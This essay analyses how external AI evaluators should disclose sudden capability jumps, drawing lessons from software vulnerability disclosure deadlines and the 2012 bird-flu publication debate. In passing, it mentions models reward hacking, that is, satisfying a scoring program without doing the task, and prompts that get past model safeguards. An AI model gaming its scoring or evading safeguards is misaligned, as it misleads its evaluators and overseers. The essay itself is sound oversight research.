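# What external evaluators should disclose when an AI model shows a sudden jump in capability

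## The choice an evaluator faces after finding a jump

External evaluators are people or organisations outside AI companies that test the companies' models or review their claims about risk. METR, a research non-profit, measures how long and difficult a task a model can finish on its own. SecureBio focuses on biology. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work inside a government. Much of this testing is for abilities that could cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Occasionally, a new model does far better on such a test than any model before it. The evaluator then has information that the public has reason to want, but that criminals might also want and rival developers certainly would.

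Evaluators often learn of a jump early because developers give them access before release, usually voluntarily. Outside testing can check a company's own claims and expose weak safeguards while there is still time to fix them. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it also alerts governments to new risks, though AISI thinks the science is too new for any evaluator to certify a model as safe. In May 2026, CAISI, a testing centre in the US Department of Commerce, agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

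How much an evaluator sees varies a great deal. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the depth of access to the model from the information provided and the time allowed. With "black-box" access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads answers. With "white-box" access, the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings and train it further. Time is usually short. AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes deeper access for models with large jumps in capability. That is sensible but a little circular, since outside testing is one way people find out that a model has jumped. The developer's own early results would have to determine how much access to give.

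Anyone can test the commercial product after release, but its safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits can prevent an evaluator from running enough trials. AISI therefore asks developers for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. An evaluator with that version may know of an ability that ordinary users will not come across for months, if ever.

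Evaluators accept secrecy in exchange for seeing models before release. METR shares information about unreleased models, including which developer it is working with, only with the researchers directly involved (METR, 2026). Those researchers use codenames even among colleagues. AISI has a codename for each main company and another for each round of testing before release.

### What counts as a jump

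A capability jump is a rise in measured ability between models that is clearly larger than the earlier trend predicted. One common measure of ability is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluator runs the model six times on each of over a hundred software tasks, fits a curve of success against the time a human expert needs, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

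AISI estimates from METR's results that horizons on software tasks have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. A model that arrives three months after its predecessor should therefore have a horizon about 1.6 times as long (2 to the power of 3/4.2) even without a jump. METR's error bars have historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction, and they have widened since. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note for METR (2026) on the method's limits, one of the method's main authors says they have no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because their results on the tasks are correlated. Even so, a doubling in three months would be poor evidence of a jump, while a tenfold rise would be much stronger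 evidence.

Like small samples, a change in elicitation can produce a jump that is not there. Elicitation covers what an evaluator uses to draw out the most a model can do: prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget. Better elicitation raises the score while the model stays the same. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. Evaluators can also inflate a model's score by tuning their prompts on the same tasks they later score, and both METR and AISI keep separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring. METR's reviewers also check successful runs for reward hacking, in which the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

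The computing budget is the easiest part of elicitation to overlook. Evaluators count it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' estimated horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14, here at an 80% success rate. An evaluator who tested the old model at the lower limit and the new one at the higher limit could report a sevenfold jump that came entirely from the change in limit.

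Holding the token budget constant removes this error. AISI did so on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to attack. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed, out of 32, rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which is real progress between models. But a low fixed budget can conceal a jump, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. AISI found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. It now recommends reporting the whole curve of performance against budget, which seems right. It also means that a claim of a jump is incomplete unless it states the budget.

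If test questions leak into the training data, a model may show a false jump by scoring well on them without improving on anything else. Shevlane and colleagues advise evaluators to keep some tests private for this reason. An evaluator who publishes its test to prove one jump may therefore make that test unreliable for detecting the next.

A test can also be saturated, meaning that models already score close to the maximum. A few more successes can then change an estimated horizon a lot, because the fitted curve has no failures on long tasks to constrain it. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When evaluators replace a saturated test with a harder one, progress that several models made but the old test couldn't measure can appear as a single jump by the latest model.

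AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows that this choice can be hard even for a careful evaluator. In February 2026, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, went well beyond that trend. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI published the result and said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. It also found a marked improvement between two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Mythos Preview, so evaluators cannot assume that jumps occur only between models with different names.

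### What to disclose, to whom and when

An evaluator that trusts its result still has to decide which of five things to disclose.

The least an evaluator can disclose is that a jump occurred, which is enough for security teams and officials to begin preparing. Knowing the size of the jump would help them judge how much to hurry, but people often repeat a striking number without its qualifications. METR (2025) had this worry about a surprising trial result, in which software developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. Readers could easily have taken it to mean that the tools were useless in general. METR's approach is to write the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to the full paper. For a jump, the one-sentence version would need to include at least the error range and the budget.

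A third item is the model's identity, which customers and regulators need in order to act on the finding, but which competitors can use to see who is ahead. In its pilot assessment of several companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tried not to invite salient comparisons between them on capabilities or safety.

To reproduce the finding, other scientists need to know how the evaluator elicited the ability. A malicious user would need the same information to reproduce the ability. The cause of the jump, such as a new training method, would interest rival developers most. An evaluator with black-box access may not know the cause, and one that does will usually have learned it from the developer in confidence.

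Each of these can go to four audiences, and the case for telling them differs.

- The developer can delay a release, strengthen safeguards or correct a mistake in the test. It also has a commercial interest in how the result sounds.
- A government can warn the operators of power stations and hospitals without telling everyone else.
- Trusted experts, such as other evaluators or biosecurity specialists, can check the finding and work on defences.
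- The public includes the people at risk, and also every rival developer and would-be attacker.

The developer may not always be the right party to tell first. AISI, for example, is still working out how to disclose findings to a developer when those findings might bear on national security. Reporting to government does not automatically serve the public either. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, report informally to a White House office, and this arrangement has raised doubts about the centre's independence. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. Citizens who have to rely on officials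 to receive a warning and act on it therefore cannot easily tell whether they did.

The evaluator must also decide when to disclose a jump, and checking the result takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation. AISI plans its testing in tiers. It starts with quick automated tests, does more manual work if those suggest a relevant increase, and follows significant jumps with extensive expert testing that can last several weeks. If release is days away, the evaluator must either report the jump on limited evidence or wait until after the model is released. METR's rule is to publish a time-horizon estimate once the model is public and METR can stand behind the estimate. That works well for ordinary releases but gives no guidance for a model that a company uses internally for months or never releases.

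### Warning, misuse and haste

Three concerns affect these choices. The first is that people should hear about a danger in time to do something about it. AISI tracks cyber capability partly so that British organisations can strengthen their defences before attackers are widely using comparable models. Withholding a finding can also harm people, although they are harder to identify than those harmed by a leaked method.

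The second concern is misuse. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards by what is communicated. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or, for an evaluator, a transcript in which the model writes out a working attack. An idea hazard needs no specifics, because the general idea, or a demonstration that something is possible, may be enough for a well-prepared reader. An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public, because someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and publicity about the most potent one shortens the search.

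Bostrom's other three types are less obvious. A template hazard comes from presenting an example that others imitate. A signalling hazard comes from what a communication reveals about its sender. Able researchers may avoid an important subject because they fear looking like cranks, and an evaluator could stay quiet about a jump for a similar reason. An evocation hazard comes from how information is presented, since a vivid account can provoke reactions that dry prose would not. This concern is in tension with the advice of Shevlane and colleagues, who recommend engaging demonstrations of dangerous abilities for policymakers and the public.

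Withholding information does not fully solve these problems. Bostrom points out that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the hidden information is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A conspicuous redaction in an evaluator's report could have a similar effect. However, Bostrom only catalogues possible harms. He does not estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of openness, so a disclosure that fits one of his categories is not necessarily a mistake.

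The third concern is race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to give up caution for speed. Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, raised it alongside misuse in 2023. They observe that dangerous abilities tend to rise with general ability, so a rival who reads a dangerous-capability result may learn that it is falling behind and decide to sacrifice safety to catch up. Economists have also studied this possibility in formal models. Disclosing results before a model's release could also alert competitors to the coming product and lead them to rush out their own.

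The paper identifies four kinds of hazardous material that could be misused. Results can reveal that a new offensive technology works and attract investment to it; the paper repeats the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Test datasets can be used to train the ability they measure. Elicitation techniques also work on similar models, and the paper urges particular caution with those that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experiment to find. A model that researchers have deliberately trained to be dangerous, in order to study it, is also hazardous. Apart from misuse, the paper warns that developers may train their models to pass well-known tests, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests, and that the tests may do harm while they run.

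It suggests that developers promptly tell one another about unexpected alignment problems, in which a model fails to behave as its makers intend, while giving only a high-level account of how they trained the model. They would report a dangerous capability only when it passed a threshold, set high to give away little detail, and would save the rest until deployment. This is a reasonable first attempt, and it separates the fact of a jump from its details. But the argument rests on plausible mechanisms and analogies, and includes no case in which a published evaluation demonstrably sped up a rival or helped a criminal. The policy is also written for developers, so it doesn't cover what an outside evaluator should do if the developer would prefer to say nothing.

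### When several evaluators know

An evaluator that finds a jump takes a risk if it follows only its own best judgement, because other people may have the same finding. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several parties can each act alone, harmful actions happen too often, even if all of them are well-meaning and unbiased.

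Suppose five evaluators have each found a way to draw a dangerous ability out of the same model, and each asks whether publishing the method would do more good than harm. The true value of publishing is −1, a net harm, but nobody can observe that number, so each evaluator estimates it. The estimates are −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.2. Their average, −0.96, is close to the true value, but the fifth evaluator expects a small benefit and publishes. The method is then public even though the other four withheld it.

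In the paper's model, a single evaluator will wrongly judge publication worthwhile about 16% of the time if evaluators' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With N evaluators, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^N, which is 29% for two evaluators, about 50% for four and 58% for five.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the parties share their evidence and reasoning, or that each require a larger apparent benefit before acting alone. In one version of their mathematical model, where the true values of possible actions vary around zero as widely as the errors in estimating them, the best threshold for apparent benefit is 0.54 with two parties and 1 with four. Either remedy would be awkward for evaluators to apply. Sharing the evidence may be the disclosure in dispute, and an evaluator required to use codenames may not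 know how many others have tested the AI model, which it would need to know to set the threshold.

By the same arithmetic, requiring several parties to agree can cause too much silence. Suppose a warning has a true value of +1 and five parties must all agree before it can go out. At least one of them will wrongly block it 58% of the time. If the developer, the evaluator and a government agency each have a veto, some warnings will be blocked that all three would have wanted if they had better information.

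How much weight the curse deserves is open to dispute. One reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not support their principle of conformity. Their own examples are mixed. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how the hydrogen bomb works and published it to open nuclear policy to public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake. The assumption that evaluators make independent errors is also doubtful. Evaluators who use similar tests and read the same papers will tend to make the same mistakes, so five of them may behave more like two or three independent ones.

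The model is most persuasive when publication cannot be undone and would probably do more harm than good. Publishing a working elicitation method fits those conditions much better than announcing only that a jump has occurred. If announcing the jump does more good than harm, it helps to have several evaluators who are free to announce it, because one over-cautious evaluator cannot then keep the warning from everyone else.

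## Software vulnerabilities: tell the vendor, set a deadline, then publish

Security researchers have long had to decide what to do with dangerous findings about other people's products. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, for instance to read private messages or take control of a phone. The code that does this is called an exploit. Publishing a vulnerability warns the product's users, but it also helps attackers find the flaw.

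Most researchers now practise coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC, a US government-funded centre, has passed reports between finders and vendors since 1988. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sums up the process as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

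### From full disclosure to deadlines

In the 1990s, someone who reported a vulnerability only to the vendor could wait a long time for a fix. Customers didn't know they were at risk, so the vendor had little reason to hurry. Some researchers turned to full disclosure, publishing everything at once on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, often with a working exploit. Vendors generally wanted secrecy until they had a patch.

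CERT/CC chose a compromise. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) told Bugtraq's readers that the centre would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that without a responsible route to publication, finders often feel they have to go public to force the vendor to act. Government Technology reported that the centre would not publish exploits, so readers would learn about a vulnerability without being given a tool to exploit it.

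Project Zero is a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, including Google's own. For more than a decade before the team existed, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some never came, so the team decided to set the date itself.

### How the deadlines work

CERT/CC forwards a report to the vendor as soon as it can. Before publishing, it may also tell trusted parties who can help, including operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk. It publishes on day 45 and includes the vendor's statement if the vendor disputes the finding. But it will probably publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious, and it allows longer if the fix requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating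 system.

Project Zero gave vendors more time but made fewer exceptions. From 2021 until November 2026 its rule was "90+30". A vendor had 90 days to release a fix. If it met the deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix, so that users had time to install it. If the vendor missed the deadline, Project Zero published on day 90, though it could grant a grace period to a vendor that committed to a fix within the next 14 days. It then published by day 120 at the latest. For bugs that attackers were already exploiting, the deadline was seven days.

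Vendors usually met these deadlines. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities that Project Zero counted from February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. Only 60, about 3%, became public without a patch. Google extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, which must have helped convince vendors that it would enforce the deadline.

Project Zero argued that publishing those few unfixed bugs helped attackers little. A typical report described one part of a longer attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually have found another bug to use instead. The argument was reasonable while building an exploit took scarce human labour.

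### Announcing a bug without its details

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announced each bug within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. Willis (2025) explained that the maker of a chip or driver may have a fix long before the phone manufacturers that use the component pass it on to customers, and that those manufacturers may not know a fix exists. Project Zero therefore published the vendor's name, the affected product, and the dates of the report and the deadline. It withheld the technical description, any exploit code and anything else that it thought would materially help someone find the bug.

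Project Zero's alerts are probably the closest precedent in software security for announcing that an AI model has made a jump while withholding the elicitation method. But AI has made even a vague alert more useful to attackers. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) relays an account from the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents could find an exploit from a rough idea of what the bug concerned, before a patch was public. Project Zero's alerts reveal less than that, since a label such as "Image Codecs" covers a lot of code. Still, the amount of detail that is safe to publish depends on what readers' tools can do with it, and that amount has shrunk since 2025.

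It is hard to tell whether the trial achieved its purpose, because the data in its public tracker can't show whether phone manufacturers began passing on fixes any faster. The tracker, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, listed 57 bugs from 2026 that vendors had fixed by 3 November. Only 11 of them had a date for when a user's device first had the fix, and in all 11 cases that was the day the vendor released it.

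The tracker did expose slow vendors. Six bugs were past their deadline, and five were in Android or Pixel, Google's own products. The two oldest had been waiting for 231 days. Listing these bugs partly answers a complaint by a reader of Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that Google isn't neutral because it benefits when people lose confidence in competitors' products. Because the tracker publishes the same facts for every vendor, outsiders can check for favouritism.

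### Does publication speed up patching?

Project Zero says that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Either vendor might have improved anyway. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated how disclosure changed the time many vendors took to release a patch. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the website that hosted Bugtraq.

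Disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, for example, it would take about 69 days to reach an even chance of having released it. At 2.5% a day, it would take about 27 days.

A simpler analysis in The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, contradicts the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. The blog plotted how long vulnerabilities went unpatched, using data from 2001 to 2003 that the same team had released. However, finders may report the worst bugs privately, and vendors tend to fix the worst bugs first, so a raw comparison can overstate the benefit of private reporting. Arora and colleagues' statistical model is a better test because it accounts for severity. It can't correct for differences that nobody recorded,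 so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

### Spectre and Meltdown: an embargo among competitors

Sometimes one vendor can't fix a problem alone. In 2017, Jann Horn of Project Zero found that modern processors leak information when they run instructions early because those instructions are predicted to be needed. A malicious program could use this to read data belonging to other programs. On 1 June, Horn reported the flaws, later known as Spectre and Meltdown, to Intel, AMD and Arm, whose designs are in most of the world's computers and phones.

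Competing companies, including chip designers, operating system makers and the largest cloud providers, had to cooperate on a fix. They agreed to an embargo until 9 January 2018, during which informed parties would not publish. Project Zero suspended its 90-day rule.

The embargo held for about seven months but ended six days early. Linux developers work in the open, so people noticed them making a large and unusually urgent change to how the system protects its memory. In late December, an AMD engineer posted a public message explaining why AMD's chips did not need the change, and the explanation hinted at the flaw. The Register, a technology news site, reported on the problem on 2 January. Google and the other researchers published the next day, 216 days after the first report to vendors, because speculation had raised the risk of an attack.

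The embargo gave the largest companies time to prepare, but some smaller cloud providers learned about the flaws from the news, and Intel had not told US-CERT, the government's cyber-response team. Project Zero normally declines to share its reports with third parties, citing leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. At least the leaks and inconsistent decisions occurred in this case. Preparation can also give away a secret, because an observer who saw several AI companies or hospitals suddenly tighten the same defence might guess why.

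Two other teams discovered Meltdown independently of Horn, and another researcher, Paul Kocher, independently discovered Spectre. They all found the flaws at around the same time, even though the underlying design was about two decades old.

### When somebody else finds the same bug

Keeping a vulnerability secret protects users only until someone dangerous finds it too. Researchers call a second, independent discovery a rediscovery or collision. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, estimates how often this happens, using data on 207 exploits from a private group of researchers, covering 2002 to 2016. In the median year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the vulnerabilities that the group was still keeping secret.

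If the risk is constant over the year, the chance that a bug remains exclusive for *t* days is (1 − 0.0576)^(*t*/365), or 98.5% for 90 days. RAND's median collision rate for 90-day periods is 0.87%, which would leave 99.1% exclusive, but medians over short periods are misleading because many periods contain no collisions. For 30-day periods, the median is zero.

Even the yearly figure may be too low. Ablon and Bogart also used a model with a constant risk of discovery to estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before outsiders disclose its vulnerability. That implies a collision rate of about 13.5% a year, more than twice the yearly figure. Part of the gap arises because the lifespan estimate excludes bugs of uncertain status and those that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code. The yearly figure is also a median, which gives little weight to years with unusually many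 collisions. Neither estimate counts bugs that intelligence agencies found and kept secret.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates of rediscovery, 12.7% overall and 21.9% for Android. The table applies the same formula to several rates, including two hypothetical ones that represent much faster discovery by AI.

| Share that others find within a year | Still exclusive after 30 days | Still exclusive after 90 days |
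|---|---|---|
| 5.76% (RAND's median year) | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| 13.5% (implied by RAND's average lifespan) | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| 21.9% (Android, treated as a yearly rate) | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 94.5% | 84.3% |
| 90% (hypothetical) | 82.8% | 56.7% |

The formula assumes constant risk, which matters a lot here. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Android and Chrome came within a month of the original disclosure. For Android, this would mean that others find about 13% of bugs in the first month, compared with the formula's 2%. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, which reports an earlier version of the study, put Android rediscovery at 19% within 90 days. People often search the same code at the same time with similar techniques, so someone else may be about to find a newly discovered bug.

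### Shorter deadlines in 2026

AI has enabled many more people to search for software vulnerabilities. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that attackers are more likely to find the same ones. On 13 November 2026, Project Zero ended its 90+30 policy. It now publishes the details of a bug 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. This period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. Google's separate policy still applies to bugs that attackers are already exploiting.

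The extra 30 days after a patch are gone because attackers can use AI to work out the bug from the patch. In RAND's older data, developing an exploit took a median of 22 days once someone had found the vulnerability. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume zero days between patch and exploit. Faster exploit development also weakens Project Zero's old argument that a published bug is of little use without a lot of further work.

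Three days later, Anthropic announced that it would shorten its 90-day deadline to 30 days for severe vulnerabilities and 45 days for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) keeps a seven-day deadline for bugs that attackers are already exploiting. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will still wait after a patch before sharing the full technical details, though for 30 days instead of 45. Both organisations think attackers have become faster, but they disagree about whether secrecy is still useful once a patch is out.

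Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no rate, and other evidence is mixed. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Echo ran three leading models on the same open-source software. Of 121 distinct potential issues, all three models found only one, two models found another 20, and only one model found each of the other 100. However, attackers can use the same model as defenders, and the overlap between users of one model may be much greater than the overlap between models. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) lists duplicates among the problems facing curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, because several people run the same tools on it.

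Finding a bug does not mean that anyone will use it. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, July 2026) reported that AI was still helping research more than attacks.

The harm from a shorter deadline is easier to estimate. Of the 57 fixed bugs on Project Zero's 2026 tracker, vendors fixed 19 within 30 days and 36 within 60. Under a 30-day rule, the other 38 would have become public before they were fixed. Those vendors were working to a 90-day deadline, and they may speed up under a shorter one, as Project Zero intends. But vendors told Project Zero that some of them might stop trying if the deadline were impossible to meet, so it is shortening the deadline gradually.

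AI may also help write patches, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities. The test was partly a response to initiatives that use AI to find and fix flaws, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without breaking something else. If finding bugs gets faster and fixing them doesn't, a short deadline will expose more users to published flaws that have no patch, while a long one will expose more users to flaws that attackers have found independently. Choosing between them requires a measured rediscovery rate, which neither Project Zero nor Anthropic has published.

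### How far the comparison with AI capabilities holds

Some findings about AI models are ordinary vulnerabilities. If an evaluator finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, the developer can fix them, so a report with a deadline makes sense. A capability jump is different because there may be nothing to patch. The developer can restrict access or delay a release, but neither measure stops another company from building a model with the same ability.

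Many of the people who can reduce the harm don't work for the developer. Hospitals can secure their networks, for example, and companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers more carefully. If the evaluator tells only the developer, those defenders are in the same position as the phone manufacturers Willis worried about. CERT/CC's practice of warning infrastructure operators before publication suits a capability jump better than Project Zero's usual refusal to involve third parties.

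Someone may rediscover a particular bug tomorrow or never, but rival developers are likely to reach a capability by following the general trend. On AISI's estimate that time horizons double every 4.2 months, a rival whose model has half the time horizon of today's leading model would match it in about 128 days. A 90-day embargo would cover 70% of that time. The formula for bugs doesn't fit capabilities, because the chance that only one developer has a capability probably stays high for a while and then falls sharply as several rivals catch up.

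An evaluator could therefore work backwards from that date. If rivals are 128 days away and defenders need 90 days to prepare, the warning has to go out by day 38. Both numbers would be rough guesses, but they would be more relevant to the danger than a deadline copied from software security.

An evaluator also has less power over the developer than Project Zero has over a vendor. Project Zero can usually study a product without the vendor's permission and publish over its objections. An evaluator with early access depends on the developer's cooperation, so it would need to negotiate any deadline before testing begins.

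Publicity also may not pressure an AI developer the way it pressures a software vendor. An unpatched bug embarrasses a vendor in front of its customers, whereas news that a model is much more capable than its rivals can be good advertising. Arora and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that publishing a jump would make a developer more careful. Publishing might have that effect if evaluators also reported that the safeguards had failed.

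### Reporting flaws in AI systems

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting the software disclosure system for general-purpose AI. It suggests a standard flaw report that identifies the system and its version, describes what happened and how to reproduce it, and names the policy that the behaviour appears to violate. The report would also record how serious and how common the problem is. A developer who receives hundreds of reports could then check the important ones first.

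The paper also recommends that developers run disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, with legal safe harbours for researchers who follow agreed rules. Someone who tests a model's safeguards in good faith may currently break the company's terms of service and risk losing their account or being sued. A coordination centre would pass reports to everyone affected. This would help because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, and the finder may not know whom to contact.

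Their broad definition of a flaw includes conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A public chatbot that gives detailed help with a biological weapon clearly qualifies, but it is less clear that a jump in capability does. A helpful-only model that succeeds at a difficult cyber task during an authorised test has done what the evaluator asked, and it may have violated no policy. The finding is still important, even if every safeguard on the public version works.

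Legal safe harbours would help independent researchers who test public products, but an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement would also need permission to disclose what it learned under that agreement.

The coordination centre is the easiest part to extend. It could accept capability reports that state the elicitation method, the computing budget and the error range, and send the method only to people who need to reproduce the result. It could also tell an evaluator whether others had reported the same jump, without naming them, which would help evaluators who otherwise have to decide alone. But it would need a rule for when to publish if no fix is coming. Software security has no such rule, because even Project Zero's strictest deadline is based on the assumption that someone can eventually repair the product.

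## Dangerous biology papers: bird flu in 2012 and AI-designed toxins in 2025

Biologists sometimes make dangerous discoveries that no vendor can patch, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. Since 2011, they have tried several times to publish a warning while withholding the details that would help someone misuse the discovery. The best-known attempt, over two papers on bird flu, failed within four months.

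### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that sometimes infects people and often kills them, but it doesn't pass easily from one person to another. In 2011, scientists weren't sure whether it ever could. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin each altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. This was gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

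The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a US government advisory panel, reviewed both papers before publication. In December 2011, it recommended that the journals publish the main finding but leave out details that would help someone recreate the viruses. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board wanted to warn the world that H5N1 could cause a pandemic while limiting the chance of misuse. An evaluator that announces a capability jump but withholds its elicitation method makes much the same choice.

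In January 2012, leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days so that scientists and governments could discuss them. The pause lasted about a year. At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February, Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data and clarified what their experiments had shown. Participants favored publishing the full papers later over publishing parts of them immediately. Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their manuscripts.

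NSABB met in closed session on 29 and 30 March to consider the new versions. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had clarified some of the science. The six dissenters wanted none of these published. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

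### Why the board changed its mind

NSABB supported unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant danger in the near term, or the danger was so great that no benefit could justify it. Its members disagreed about whether Fouchier's revised paper was that dangerous.

The majority thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the paper would not help anyone do harm soon. The minority read the same manuscript and concluded that some of the viruses could spread through the air and seemed as lethal as the original strain. The minority were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had used less virulent strains. The eighteen voting members had questioned the authors and still could not agree on a basic fact about the experiment. An evaluator that asks a panel of experts how dangerous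 its finding is should expect similar disagreements.

Board members also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought health officials who knew which changes helped the virus spread might recognise a dangerous strain sooner in birds or other animals, and could choose better vaccines to stockpile. New data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild had strengthened this argument. The minority replied that natural viruses might evolve differently from laboratory ones, so officials could end up watching for the wrong changes. They added that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. This was a good objection, because knowing which changes to look for helps only if officials can detect them in time to act.

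The majority also favoured publication for the sake of international cooperation. The virus was endemic in other parts of the world, and they feared that the United States would appear to be hoarding information that health officials there needed, which would damage the collaborations on which flu preparedness depended.

Outsiders could read the board's reasoning, but some of the evidence it considered never became public. Its briefing materials included unpublished data on the spread of the virus and classified security information.

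### No lawful way to share the details

Redaction also had a practical problem. Health officials and vaccine researchers in many countries would have needed the missing details, so somebody would have had to store them, decide who qualified and send them out. No organisation had that job in 2012, and the WHO meeting had concluded that nobody could build such a system quickly enough, partly because national laws differed.

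NSABB acknowledged that many of the difficulties were legal. For example, the Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. American export controls generally exempt information that is already public, so sending details privately to selected foreign laboratories could be legally harder than publishing them.

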